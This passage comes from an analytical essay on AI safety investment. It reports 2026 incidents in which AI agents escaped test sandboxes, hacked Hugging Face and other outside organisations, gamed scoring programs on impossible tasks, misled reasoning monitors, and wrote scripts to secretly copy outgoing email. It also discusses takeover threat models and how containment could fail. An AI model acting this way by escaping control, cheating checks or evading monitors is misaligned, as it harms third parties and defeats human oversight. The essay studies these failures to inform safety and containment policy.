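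For identical firms, cheaper compute lowers safety if θ is greater than α/β and raises it if θ is smaller. Jensen and colleagues checked this numerically for many sets of values but did not prove it in general. They note that θ could be low or even negative where only safe products sell, as with self-driving cars. Nobody has measured θ for systems that could escape human control. If it is high, a developer that keeps its safety share constant as its compute grows will fall behind on safety.

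### Safety research that speeds up capability

Spillover can cancel the benefit of safety investment even when a developer has no rivals, but competition makes the problem worse because other developers can copy a useful finding. The clearest example of spillover is the training on human preferences described earlier.

In Gan's equations, ordinary spillover does little harm because extra compute for capability research adds much less hazard than extra compute for safety removes. At the reference shares, giving capability research one more percentage point of compute ends the takeoff period 0.11 months earlier and raises cumulative hazard by about 0.009, while giving safety one more point lowers it by 0.093. Even if safety compute advanced capability as much as capability compute does, this side effect would cancel only about a tenth of the benefit.

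However, a single discovery can have a much larger effect than the compute that produced it. If a safety project finds a method that makes all capability research 10 percent more productive, the same equations show the takeoff period ending about a month sooner and the risk rising from 75 to 77 percent. The finding does more good than harm if it also lowers the hazard by more than about 6 percent, which is less than an ordinary month of safety research achieves in this model. The break-even point is about the same when the starting risk is lower, because the added risk from a faster takeoff shrinks with the hazard.

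A method that can improve both safety and capability has to reduce hazard more when rivals use it only for capability. Suppose three developers each contribute a third of the hazard and all use the method to speed up, but only one also uses it to make its models safer. The method then has to lower that developer's hazard by about 18 percent to break even. The most harmful discoveries are therefore those that every company wants for capability but few use for safety.

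One reply to the concern that safety work speeds up capabilities is that capability researchers would soon have found a valuable method anyway. If they would have found it three months later, the safety project sped up progress by three months at most. Another reply is that the methods developers adopt are those that improve a product, since these carry little or no alignment tax. Both replies have some merit, but the second also means that companies will fund such methods without outside help. Public and charitable funders would add more by supporting work that no company can sell, such as checking whether a model would deceive its developers.

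## What the AI control failures of 2026 show

The models in the earlier sections depend on guesses about how often AI systems escape control and how much safety work would prevent it. In 2026, AI agents broke into real organisations' computers several times. These cases show a good deal about how control fails, but much less about whether low safety spending was to blame.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

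In July, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never meant to release, could attack software. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must turn a given weakness in a program into a working attack. To measure each model's full ability, OpenAI switched off the safeguards it uses for customers. It ran the test in a sandbox, a computing environment sealed off from the internet.

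The agents got out through a flaw in a service that supplied them with software. According to OpenAI, they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers between 11 and 13 July, obtained login credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. In the process, they misused an account and a server belonging to customers of two other companies. On 19 July, agents took administrator control of part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected.

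OpenAI had several chances to step in earlier. On 26 May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with others and noticed forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert and responders traced it to ExploitGym, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after the agents crashed the software service, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. The responders rebuilt the service, and the tests resumed on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day.

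OpenAI noticed new suspicious activity on 19 July, eight days after the break-in began. It connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had announced the intrusion and 55 days after the internal team's first observation. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed some signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI concedes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand in early July what the agents' messages meant, although responders had seen them in June.

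METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of the 1,200 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents that began looking for ways to cheat usually had an impossible task. Their written reasoning shows that they expected the scoring program to check how they had reached their answers, but it did not. METR thinks the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, whereas OpenAI describes them as looking for solutions to copy.

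METR's inquiry was narrow. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which set the period they could examine and could redact anything that was not public. The inquiry did not cover the earlier training incidents or OpenAI's response, so the account of the warnings OpenAI missed comes from OpenAI itself.

### Claude on the open internet

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. An outside firm, Irregular, had built the tests. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open.

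In the most damaging case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the test's fictional target and gained access to several hundred rows of its data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on the public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one belonging to a security company, which the model then broke into. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application before it concluded that the target was real and stopped.

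Anthropic found all three incidents within two days of starting to look, but the earliest dated from April. Neither of the two victims it could initially reach had noticed anything. In August, the company found a batch of transcripts that its search had missed, which Anthropic reports contained a fourth incident. An early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into third parties' systems in January, about seven months before the discovery. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained in a letter to Anthropic that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the first three incidents.

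Anthropic changed its mind about the cause of the incidents. In July it thought they were closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because Claude's written reasoning described the internet as simulated. It then reran the models from chosen points in the transcripts, with the evidence edited. Mythos 5 kept attacking when Anthropic made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model continued its attack in most reruns, so its original decision to stop may have been luck. Opus 4.7 behaved better, attacking much less often when it saw signs that nobody had authorised the attack.

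### Agents with permission to go online

Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions online during testing. The institute had given the model internet access on purpose, so a faulty sandbox cannot explain these actions. *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026) reports such actions in 10 of 122 test runs, or about 8 percent. With so few runs, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 14 percent.

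In October, the research company Trajectory Labs gave agents a deliberately impossible task, obtaining official answers to mathematics problems that did not exist, and repeatedly told them never to stop. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian account based on press coverage, reports that about 40 agents searched for administrator credentials and private test records on the website of Epoch AI, which runs the real mathematics test. When the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the site, some agents found the real server and went back to it.

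Epoch AI noticed the traffic and opened a channel for the agents to write to its staff. In three hours, it logged 487 messages and more than 200 attempts to reach the test records. Trajectory Labs says the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this. If they did, models from at least two developers have now attempted break-ins after being given impossible tasks.

### Causes that money could have removed

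Miner's *“The AI Escaped” Is Four Different Stories* (2026) sorts the year's headlines into four kinds of failure and finds that infrastructure was the weak point in three of them. The fourth was a controlled study. The records largely support this account of how the agents got out. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the tests had been offline as intended. Anthropic and Irregular could have tested every route to the internet beforehand, watched the logs while the tests ran and read more transcripts afterwards. Telling Claude which systems it was allowed to attack might have been enough to prevent the incidents.

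OpenAI could have screened its test for impossible tasks. ExploitGym's creators had warned that some of the 898 tasks might have no solution, and 198 remain unsolved by any model. Those 198 are 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Screening would not need a scientific advance, though it would take skilled work because, as METR notes, it is not always easy to tell whether a weakness can be exploited.

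Better monitoring might also have stopped the attack. OpenAI had mostly monitored the written reasoning of the agents that help its staff write code, and did much less of this monitoring in research tests. OpenAI says its present system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, but it makes this claim with hindsight, about a system it expanded because of the incident. An alert is also useless if the people who receive it let the test continue, as they did on 27 June. More money would have helped that night only if it had paid for people who understood what they were seeing and had the authority to stop the test.

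Several of these fixes cost so little that a tight budget is unlikely to explain their absence. Writing a sentence about which systems are off limits, for example, costs nothing. The companies did not consider these tests dangerous, and Anthropic admits that a test with only fictional targets can look low-risk.

### Causes that need research

An open connection let Claude reach other companies, but it doesn't explain why Claude attacked them. Both developers partly blame reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to earn the reward for a task. Some of OpenAI's training tasks were broken, and the models earned rewards for getting around the fault by exploring systems they should not have been in. OpenAI found that this probing became more common during one of the training runs that produced its research model.

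Money can reduce the number of broken training tasks. Anthropic reviews the environments in which its models practise, but says that by spring 2026 it was producing them faster than it could check them. In April it froze changes for about a month and found problems in more than 10 percent of the environments in use. Anthropic hadn't cut its reviewing, but the number of environments had grown faster, much as safety's share of compute can shrink while the safety budget rises.

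Anthropic also tested what such a lapse might do by training a model on 80 environments that the company knew were open to cheating. It then put the model through simulations based partly on the summer's incidents. The model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated outside systems, and it repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring. Neither the same model before this training nor several released models behaved as badly. This is the best evidence from 2026 that neglecting one kind of safety work makes AI systems more dangerous, because it compares the same model before and after training on flawed environments. The experiment does not show how large the effect would be in ordinary training, where most environments are sound.

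Even careful reviewers miss some faults, and at Anthropic they sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. Other problems have no known remedy. Anthropic found no single cause in training for Mythos 5's tendency to explain away evidence that it was on the real internet, and its pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment this severe. When Anthropic later recreated the situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models. The newer models are much better, but 30 percent is still alarming, and the company can only suggest that newer training methods explain the difference.

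Unsolved research problems can also undermine the safety measures that developers pay for. Anthropic tested its new monitors on the old transcripts. The monitors that block actions as they happen worked reliably, but one that reads the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. Doubling spending on this second type of monitor would not have helped in this case.

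Safety work may occasionally introduce new faults. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, OpenAI suspects the cause was training meant to help models resist prompt injections, hostile instructions hidden in the material an agent reads.

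### What the companies moved and when

Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. That is just under 3 percent of its workforce at the end of September, and probably a larger share of its workforce at the time of the move. Some researchers also temporarily left model training to work on safeguards and security, and the product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

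The reassignment began in April (Fortune, 2026), before Anthropic knew about any of the incidents, although Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) mentions it alongside the company's response to them. Anthropic acted because its models had become valuable enough for well-resourced attackers to steal and because its own use of agents had outgrown its controls. The effort tightened many internal systems but overlooked the tests run by outside firms, where all four break-ins happened.

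Anthropic and OpenAI later responded to the incidents by pausing some of their work and adding safeguards. Anthropic built a monitor that blocks escape attempts during tests and alerts a person, moved its riskiest internal tests to stronger sandboxes, and set rules for outside testers, who must now confirm that a challenge has a solution. OpenAI added layers of network isolation and extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning to training and testing. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and expects them to pause the work if they cannot rule out a real problem within another 30.

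Neither has said what any of this cost, and the earlier estimate of Anthropic's safety compute would not include the 150 engineers.

### Why incident counts do not settle the question

Anthropic started its security drive in April, and three of its four known incidents happened from April onwards. It is more likely that more capable models led to both than that safety spending caused the failures. Developers tend to spend more on safety when they think the danger is rising, so spending and failures can increase together even if each dollar prevents harm.

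There is no comparison group to show whether the level of safety investment affected these failures. No company had the same models as Anthropic but a smaller security team, and none of the investigations identifies a budget cut that came before a failure.

The counts also depend on how thoroughly each developer looks for incidents. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that two developers each have ten serious incidents. One reviews its records closely and finds eight, while the other barely looks and finds one. If the careful developer then halves its incidents to five and still finds 80 percent of them, it will report four and still seem four times as dangerous as the other.

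The value of a report of no incidents depends on how thoroughly the developer searched, since a developer that has never searched can truthfully report none. After the missed batch turned up, Anthropic widened its review from 141,006 transcripts to about 481 million. A first scan narrowed these to 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed, and Anthropic found no further incidents as severe. This is fairly reassuring about Anthropic, although a Claude model's reasoning had already misled one monitor and could have misled this review too. After an initial scan of its own tests, METR (2026) had no evidence by the end of August that agents had hacked anyone.

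Disclosure is mostly voluntary, and each announcement makes others more likely. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler warned that two disclosures in nine days "do not establish an industry pattern". METR says that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators affected some of its decisions in drafting and editing its report, though it stands by its conclusions.

Public databases then date incidents by when they were reported. The AI Incident Database dates the malicious Python package to 30 July, the day Anthropic announced it. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) is dated 1 September, although the break-ins happened between April and July. A chart of such entries against safety spending would therefore show the timing of press coverage rather than of the incidents.

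Deployment has also grown. If serious incidents had risen from one to four while Anthropic's spending on research compute grew fivefold, incidents per dollar of compute would have fallen by a fifth.

### Data that could answer it

Developers would first have to report how many hours their agents run, what those agents can reach, and every failure above an agreed level of severity. They would also have to measure what share of failures they find, for example by planting staged incidents in the records. If reviewers catch 60 of 100 staged incidents and also find 12 real ones, there were probably about 20 real ones in total, provided the staged incidents are as hard to spot as the real ones.

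Spending would then have to vary for reasons unrelated to danger. A developer could choose at random which tests get an extra safety measure, such as a human reviewer, and compare the results in sealed simulations. If 8 percent of runs normally fail, as at the British institute, the developer would need about 540 runs with the measure and 540 without to have an 80 percent chance of detecting, by the usual statistical standard, that the measure halves the failure rate. At the rate in Anthropic's first review, six runs in 141,006, it would need about 1.1 million of each. Such experiments are therefore practical only in tests hard enough to make models misbehave often, and those tests may not represent everyday work.

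Detailed investigations could help sooner. According to The Decoder, METR wants outsiders to establish which safeguards were active, whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. METR expects a full inquiry to take weeks or months. Investigators could also record who was responsible for each missing safeguard and why it was missing. A pattern of unfilled posts or refused requests for chips would then be direct evidence that low investment contributes to failures.

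Aviation has better records because American airlines had to report their finances, flights and accidents for decades. The economist Nancy Rose used these records to study 35 large airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that less profitable carriers tended to have more accidents, particularly the smaller ones. Her result makes it more plausible that financial pressure can weaken safety before anyone decides to weaken it.

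Her numbers should not be applied to AI. Profit is not the same as safety spending, and AI developers have been short of chips and attention more than money. Unlike an aircraft, an AI system may search for ways around its own safety systems, and its failures can go unnoticed for seven months, which is rare for a crash. Airlines also fly similar aircraft for decades, so last year's accident rate is a fair guide to next year's, whereas an AI developer may replace its best model several times in a year. In either industry, a long record of small failures is not enough to estimate the chance of one far larger than any recorded.

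## When a loss of control stays local and when it becomes global

As far as anyone knows, the people running the agents in the break-ins of 2026 could still switch them off. A control failure becomes a worldwide problem if people lose that ability and the damage keeps spreading. Five conditions make this more likely: the system can resist correction, it can keep running outside its developer's machines, many copies fail together, it advances faster than people respond, and no comparable system or institution restrains it.

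### Different thresholds for losing control

Estimates of the danger are hard to compare because people mean different things by losing control. Paul Christiano, who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026, defines it in terms of political power. In the lectures he and Wiblin published in November, he says an AI takeover has happened when AI systems pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, much as humans do now. Anyone who tried to stop them, even the American president, would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Christiano would consider this terrible even if nobody died, because people would no longer govern themselves.

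Barrett and Baum (2017), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, put the threshold later. They assume, without endorsing the view, that losing control to a superintelligent system is not in itself a catastrophe, because the system might use its power well. Other estimates cover only deaths. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent, according to Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI*. The same event could therefore count as a takeover for Christiano without being a catastrophe for Barrett and Baum or the extinction that Hubinger describes.

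A loss of control could also be more serious than the failures of 2026 without being permanent, if people could reverse it only by causing ruinous harm. Zvi Mowshowitz raises this possibility in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026). A company whose AI agents had taken over its systems might be unable to afford to undo the damage, or might not survive the attempt. If a country's hospitals and payment systems all ran on one compromised model, its government could order a shutdown but might keep putting it off because people would die.

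### What a failure needs in order to spread

An AI system resists correction when it prevents people from retraining it or shutting it down. Training that rewards high scores could encourage this, since a system gets no more reward once people switch it off. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports Christiano's view that a capable system could recruit human allies and play people with conflicting goals off against each other. It could also hide who was responsible for what. If a government took drastic action to shut down AI, ordinary people might not know whether the cause was an AI attack or an abuse of power by a government or technology company.

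Two incidents provide some evidence of the skills involved. OpenAI's agents took administrator control of part of the company's research infrastructure. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) describe an incident with an Anthropic model as social engineering, which means manipulating people into helping. They campaign against building superhuman AI, so their wording may not be neutral. Neither incident involved a system resisting shutdown. Developers could make such resistance harder by keeping a way to cut power that does not depend on the affected computers, and by agreeing in advance who may use it.

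Shutting a system down at its developer achieves little if it is also running elsewhere. Jack Clark describes in his newsletter a research demonstration in which AI-driven software, given purpose-built tools, spread between machines and ran on stolen computing power. The most capable models would be harder to spread this way because they need far more hardware, and someone is more likely to notice the theft of that much computing power.

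A human thief could also take a model out of its developer's reach. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports Christiano's statement that "extremely unsophisticated actors" recently got into the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic and had enough access to extract most of their algorithmic work. Mowshowitz doubts that any company could protect a model from a determined state while running it on several commercial cloud services, but he thinks a company would have at least some chance of protecting a model it kept in-house.

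Theft would also make it harder to stop development. Christiano worries that the United States might decide further work was unsafe only after an adversary had stolen the technology. American leaders would then have to continue work they considered dangerous or stop while the other country continued. Stronger security would prevent that dilemma, but Christiano thinks the companies would need at least several months, and possibly six to twelve, to put it in place.

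One agent's failure matters much more when thousands of others share its weights and therefore its faults. About 700 of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Yudkowsky and colleagues cite the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's description of several AI "civilizations" that started, ended and started again over the summer. Deleting a group of agents does not help much if the next group runs on the same weights and receives the same impossible tasks.

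Shared faults also weaken monitoring. Suppose, for illustration, that each of three monitors misses 10 percent of dangerous actions. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three miss only 0.1 percent of those actions. If they are copies of one model and miss the same actions, all three miss 10 percent, and the second and third monitors catch nothing that the first one misses. Developers can reduce this danger by using monitors with different training and by preventing agents from exchanging messages.

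Whether people can contain a failure also depends on how quickly they respond. Suppose an escaped system doubles the computing power it holds every three days, again an invented figure. If people stop it within an hour, its computing power has grown by about 1 percent. Eight days passed between the start of the Hugging Face break-in and OpenAI noticing suspicious activity. In that time, the system's computing power would grow to about six times its original level, and after three weeks it would reach 128 times. Real growth would slow as the system ran out of poorly defended machines, but an early response would still prevent far more harm than a late one.

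A system could acquire more than computing power. In his second lecture, Christiano also discussed cyberattacks, manipulation campaigns, new weapons and control of robots, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). The evidence is much stronger for cyberattacks than for the others. Weapons and robots depend on factories, materials and delivery, which would give people more time to react. A system could avoid some of those delays by persuading people to do the physical work.

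A rival AI of similar strength could still restrain a system that met the other four conditions. Barrett and Baum call this AI enforcement, in which one AI system prevents another from gaining overwhelming power, and they note that the enforcing system must be both able and motivated to do so. An intelligence explosion could leave rivals unable to do this if it put one developer's models months ahead of everyone else's. Rivals might also lack the motivation if all the leading models came from similar training and had similar faults.

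Human institutions helped keep AI agents in check in 2026, when Hugging Face and Epoch AI both noticed agents attacking them. But some of Claude's victims noticed nothing, so outside defenders miss some failures even at today's level of capability.

### How the conditions combine

Engineers use a diagram called a fault tree to work out how small failures combine into a large one. Its branches meet at gates. At an AND gate, every event below must happen to cause the event above, while at an OR gate any one of them is enough. For example, a sleeping family is in a fire without warning if a fire starts AND the smoke alarm stays silent. The alarm stays silent if its battery is flat OR somebody has unplugged it.

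Barrett and Baum's tree for a catastrophe caused by a superintelligent AI has six conditions under its main branches:

1. AI systems can become superintelligent by improving themselves.
2. People build a system that starts this process.
3. Containment fails.
4. People fail to give the system safe goals.
5. The system does not make its own goals safe.
6. Nothing deters it from acting on unsafe goals.

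All six must hold, so preventing any one of them prevents this kind of catastrophe. Barrett and Baum give no probabilities because they consider many of the inputs highly uncertain.

The choice between an OR gate and an AND gate can matter more than the probabilities. Barrett and Baum first write that containment fails if limits on self-improvement fail *or* if people cannot contain the resulting superintelligence. They then restate this as though both must fail. If the two failures are independent and have invented chances of 50 and 40 percent, containment fails 70 percent of the time under the first version and 20 percent under the second. The second version makes more sense, because people only need to contain a superintelligence if the limits on self-improvement have failed.

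The third condition in Barrett and Baum's tree, that the AI escapes containment, covers most of what separates a local failure from a global one. A system has escaped containment if it runs outside its developer's machines, spreads faster than people respond and faces no capable rival. The tree includes restrictions that developers build into AI systems and enforcement by other AI systems, but it leaves out containment by the rest of society, such as an electricity company's ability to run its grid by hand.

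Their account also suggests that the conditions are linked. If self-improvement happens very quickly, people have no time to correct the system's goals as it learns and less chance to contain it. Because both problems share a cause, it is misleading to multiply the conditions' probabilities as if they were independent.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is an 80 percent chance that the most capable AI system involved in a failure is moderately capable and a 20 percent chance that it is extremely capable. Suppose also that each of the five conditions for global spread has a 10 percent chance of holding in the first case and a 90 percent chance in the second.

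| | Moderate capability | Extreme capability | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of this capability | 80% | 20% | 100% |
| Chance that any one condition holds | 10% | 90% | 26% |
| Chance that all five hold | 0.001% | 59% | 11.8% |

The chance that all five conditions hold is 11.8 percent, about a hundred times higher than the 0.12 percent found by multiplying their individual 26 percent chances together. Multiplying gives too low a figure because extreme capability tends to bring all five conditions at once. The error is smaller if capability matters less. If each condition has a 20 percent chance without extreme capability and a 60 percent chance with it, instead of 10 and 90, the correct figure is 1.6 percent, about nine times higher than the 0.17 percent found by multiplying.

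The common cause also affects which safeguards are worth funding. Suppose a new shutdown method cuts the chance of successful resistance from 10 to 1 percent for a moderately capable system, but leaves it at 90 percent for an extremely capable one. The multiplication would show a 28 percent reduction in risk, although the method has almost no effect. A method that did nothing against moderate systems but halved the chance of successful resistance by extreme ones would cut the risk in half. Safeguards that work well in today's tests may therefore do little to prevent global failures unless they also work against much stronger systems.

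Barrett and Baum's tree includes safety research at more points than any other intervention. It covers three approaches to giving an AI system safe goals, five ways each approach could fail, and two periods in which the failure could happen, which gives 30 points where encouraging research might help. The count does not show how much research would help at each point. Some failures, such as a coding error, may be much easier to prevent than others, such as a philosophical mistake about which goals are safe.

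### What the Hugging Face agents lacked

In his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Christiano made the most prominent argument that the year's incidents resembled the start of something larger. He helped invent the method of training on human preferences described earlier and was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency. He spoke for himself, not for OpenAI.

His argument starts with training, where developers reward models for high scores and the models increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. The agents that attacked Hugging Face began by trying to cheat on impossible tasks and ended up controlling the computers that ran their evaluation.

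The summary published with the lectures, which the interviewer Rob Wiblin introduces, describes this as almost the same course an AI takeover attempt would follow. It lists the two main missing escalations as the agents seeing humans as obstacles to overcome and having the ambition to take over completely.

The two escalations that didn't happen both concern the agents' goals, but the agents probably also lacked the means to take over. Many copies failed together, and for eight days they moved faster than OpenAI responded, but they still depended on OpenAI's computers to run. If they had wanted to take over and had the same abilities, they would probably have done more damage before OpenAI stopped them, but a lasting takeover seems unlikely. Christiano worries about future models that have both the ambition and the means.

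Greater capability might also lead an AI system to seek wider control. Mowshowitz argues that when a task is hard enough, an AI system's best option is to take over whatever grades its work. Keeping that control might require compromising the whole company, and protecting the company from outside interference might require much more. Christiano thinks humanity could find it hard to recover from a similar incident with a far more advanced model.

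Mowshowitz suspects that many people disagree with Christiano on this point, and he gives several ways such an incident could end better. The system might get its reward and then lose interest in further control, or decide that a takeover was too risky. People might also notice the problem while they could still fix it. The July attack doesn't show which outcome is most likely, because OpenAI stopped the agents before any of these outcomes could happen.

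### Christiano's estimate

Christiano puts the risk of an AI takeover over the next year closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent. He gave this estimate on a podcast recorded after the lectures, Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026). He sees perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down. If they build it as quickly and easily as they can, he thinks the chance of a takeover is "something like a coin flip". He emphasises that all such numbers are subjective, because nobody has a quantitative model or comparable events to base them on.

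If a third of full-speed futures produce superintelligence within a year, and half of those lead to a takeover in the same year, the one-year risk is about 17 percent. This is consistent with Christiano's statement that racing ahead without precautions would make the one-year risk significantly more than 10 percent, but that does not make the estimate right. The estimate depends heavily on the forecast of superintelligence. If the chance of superintelligence within a year were one in thirty instead of one in three, the same calculation would give less than 2 percent.

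Christiano's estimate of a 10 percent risk, spread evenly over twelve months, comes to about 0.9 percent a month for the whole industry. The AI Futures Project proposed a ceiling of about 1 percent a month for each company, so his estimate would stay under that ceiling even if all the risk came from one developer. He still wants developers to slow down immediately, partly because he expects the danger to grow and thinks developers could not stop safely once it had. A monthly ceiling responds to the current risk, but he is concerned about whether people will still be able to lower the risk later.

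His estimate has risen quickly. In September he put the risk at 4 percent over one year and 15 percent over three, according to Inc. Russia. He told Patel he had changed his mind because of AI systems' recent performance on research problems in mathematics and computer science, and because of recent reports that Anthropic's rate of progress had roughly doubled. Those reports are a weak basis for such a large change, given how uncertain METR was about the doubling.

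Mowshowitz, who shares many of Christiano's fears, thinks forecasters have reacted too strongly. In *AI #194*, on his blog thezvi, he accepts that people could permanently lose control in 2027, but tells readers to prepare as well for life still being mostly normal in 2029. A 2027 without a takeover would be only weak evidence against Christiano, who puts the chance of no takeover at about 90 percent.

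### What the sceptics say

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and former chief AI scientist at Meta, denies that incidents like the Hugging Face attack are a warning of takeover. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports that he considers such incidents "totally preventable" and blames poor oversight and badly designed sandboxes. He made these comments before Christiano's lectures, so they are not a direct response.

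LeCun is largely right about how the agents got out, and better sandboxes would have stopped several of the incidents. But he goes too far when he says the agents did exactly what people had asked. Nobody asked OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face, and Mythos 5 misbehaved in British tests where it had permission to use the internet. Preventable failures are also still worrying when the companies with the most experience didn't prevent them.

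LeCun made a different argument in Seoul in October, according to *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026). He called an AI takeover science fiction and said that AI improves gradually across many fields, so a system with superhuman powers cannot suddenly appear and dominate people. Gradual progress would make several of the five conditions less likely, because it would give institutions time to adapt and make it harder for one system to get far ahead of its rivals.

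However, he also said that current AI mostly reproduces what people already know, except in mathematics and software development, two of the skills AI research depends on most. If AI systems can already do original work in those fields, they could speed up the research that improves them everywhere else. LeCun could reply that progress would still stall without a better understanding of the physical world, which he thinks current systems lack. Christiano disagrees and argues that a system could become too capable for humans to control even if it were trained entirely inside a data centre.

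Other sceptics accept that AI is dangerous but doubt that it will cause extinction soon. Antena 3 reports that the AI researcher Gary Marcus has said AI could worsen cyberattacks, biological weapons and disinformation, but that he sees no credible near-term scenario in which humanity disappears. His view is compatible with much of what Christiano fears, because a takeover need not kill everyone. They disagree partly about probability and partly about which outcomes to count.

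### Handing over control bit by bit

People could also lose control without any attack, by giving AI systems one responsibility after another until people could no longer manage without them. Each step might make sense by itself. A bank that let AI approve loans could lend faster than its competitors, which would then have to do the same. Christiano similarly indicated in his second lecture that not using AI carries risks while other people, companies and countries use it.

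Handing work over to AI becomes difficult to reverse when people lose the skills to do it themselves. Suppose a ministry lets AI draft its decisions and does not replace the tenth of its experienced staff who leave each year. After ten years, about 35 percent of the original experienced staff remain, and they may have spent most of that time approving drafts instead of writing them. The ministry could still switch the AI off, but its staff would no longer be able to do the work without it.

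Something similar is already happening in AI development, where people read only a tiny fraction of what agents produce. Christiano expects people will soon find large parts of this work extremely hard to follow and have to rely on AI to review other AI. They would then be in charge of the process without being able to tell whether it was going well.

Good alignment would not necessarily prevent a handover of control to AI. Mowshowitz writes in *AI #197* (thezvi) that many people now say they oppose handing the future to AI, but that very strong forces would push towards it once superintelligence existed. He thinks every known alternative looks even worse in some way, and adds that "'Handover is not the plan' is not a plan." This is commentary, and he does not measure how far control has already shifted.

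Barrett and Baum's tree has no branch for a gradual handover, because it begins with a system that improves itself and escapes containment. A gradual handover doesn't require an escape. The system also doesn't need to resist correction, because the people who depend on it may object to switching it off.

Gradually handing responsibilities to AI also makes a sudden failure more dangerous. An AI system that already runs a company's computers, payments and communications has fewer defences to overcome if it later turns out to be misaligned. Slowing the development of new models alone would not prevent this, because organisations could keep handing responsibilities to existing models. Organisations would also need to keep some staff who can do the work without AI, and practise running without it often enough to know that they still can.

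### Spending that helps after a failure has begun

Most safety research aims to prevent control failures, but some safety investments limit the damage once a failure has started. Suppose, for illustration, that AI developers have four serious failures a year and each has a 1 percent chance of spreading worldwide. The chance of a global failure is then about 4 percent a year. Halving either the number of failures or the chance that each one spreads would reduce it to about 2 percent.

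Containment works against failures with very different causes. A team that can cut off a group of agents within an hour is useful whether the agents are misaligned, badly configured or controlled by a thief. The team does not need to understand the agents' goals before stopping them. Prevention has to deal with each cause separately, and may miss one that nobody has thought of.

Containment has to work against a system that has just defeated the developer's other safeguards. If that system is extremely capable, it may also defeat the response team. Money for containment is therefore best spent on measures that stay effective as models improve. For example, a physical power switch is likely to stay effective longer than an AI monitor that a more capable model could fool.

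The power switch and the authority to use it must exist before the failure. Christiano compares them to brakes, and said in his third lecture that we may already have reached the point where "our brakes are not good enough". He proposes slowing down now, by not training larger and smarter models, until companies and governments have built the means to slow down later. Developers can practise part of this by staging false incidents and timing how long staff take to shut the agents down.

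Published figures on safety investment would reveal little about how well a company is prepared to respond to an incident. Anthropic's 6 percent estimate covers research compute, whereas incident response depends mostly on trained staff and secure systems. A company could dismiss its entire overnight response team without changing its reported safety share. The figure would be more informative if companies also reported how many people are on call, what authority they have to stop work, and how recent drills went.

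Some of the most useful spending would take place outside AI companies. Banks, hospitals and electricity suppliers can fix known weaknesses in their software, keep offline backups, and maintain ways to operate by hand. Governments can plan how to tell the public about an AI emergency if normal channels are unreliable. None of this would stop an AI system from escaping, but the system would have fewer machines to take over, and people could shut down the affected ones with less disruption.

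These measures are useful even if no AI system ever attempts a takeover. A hospital that can switch to paper records during an AI-driven attack can do the same when criminals lock its computers or a storm cuts off its power.

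## Could safety problems stop an intelligence explosion?

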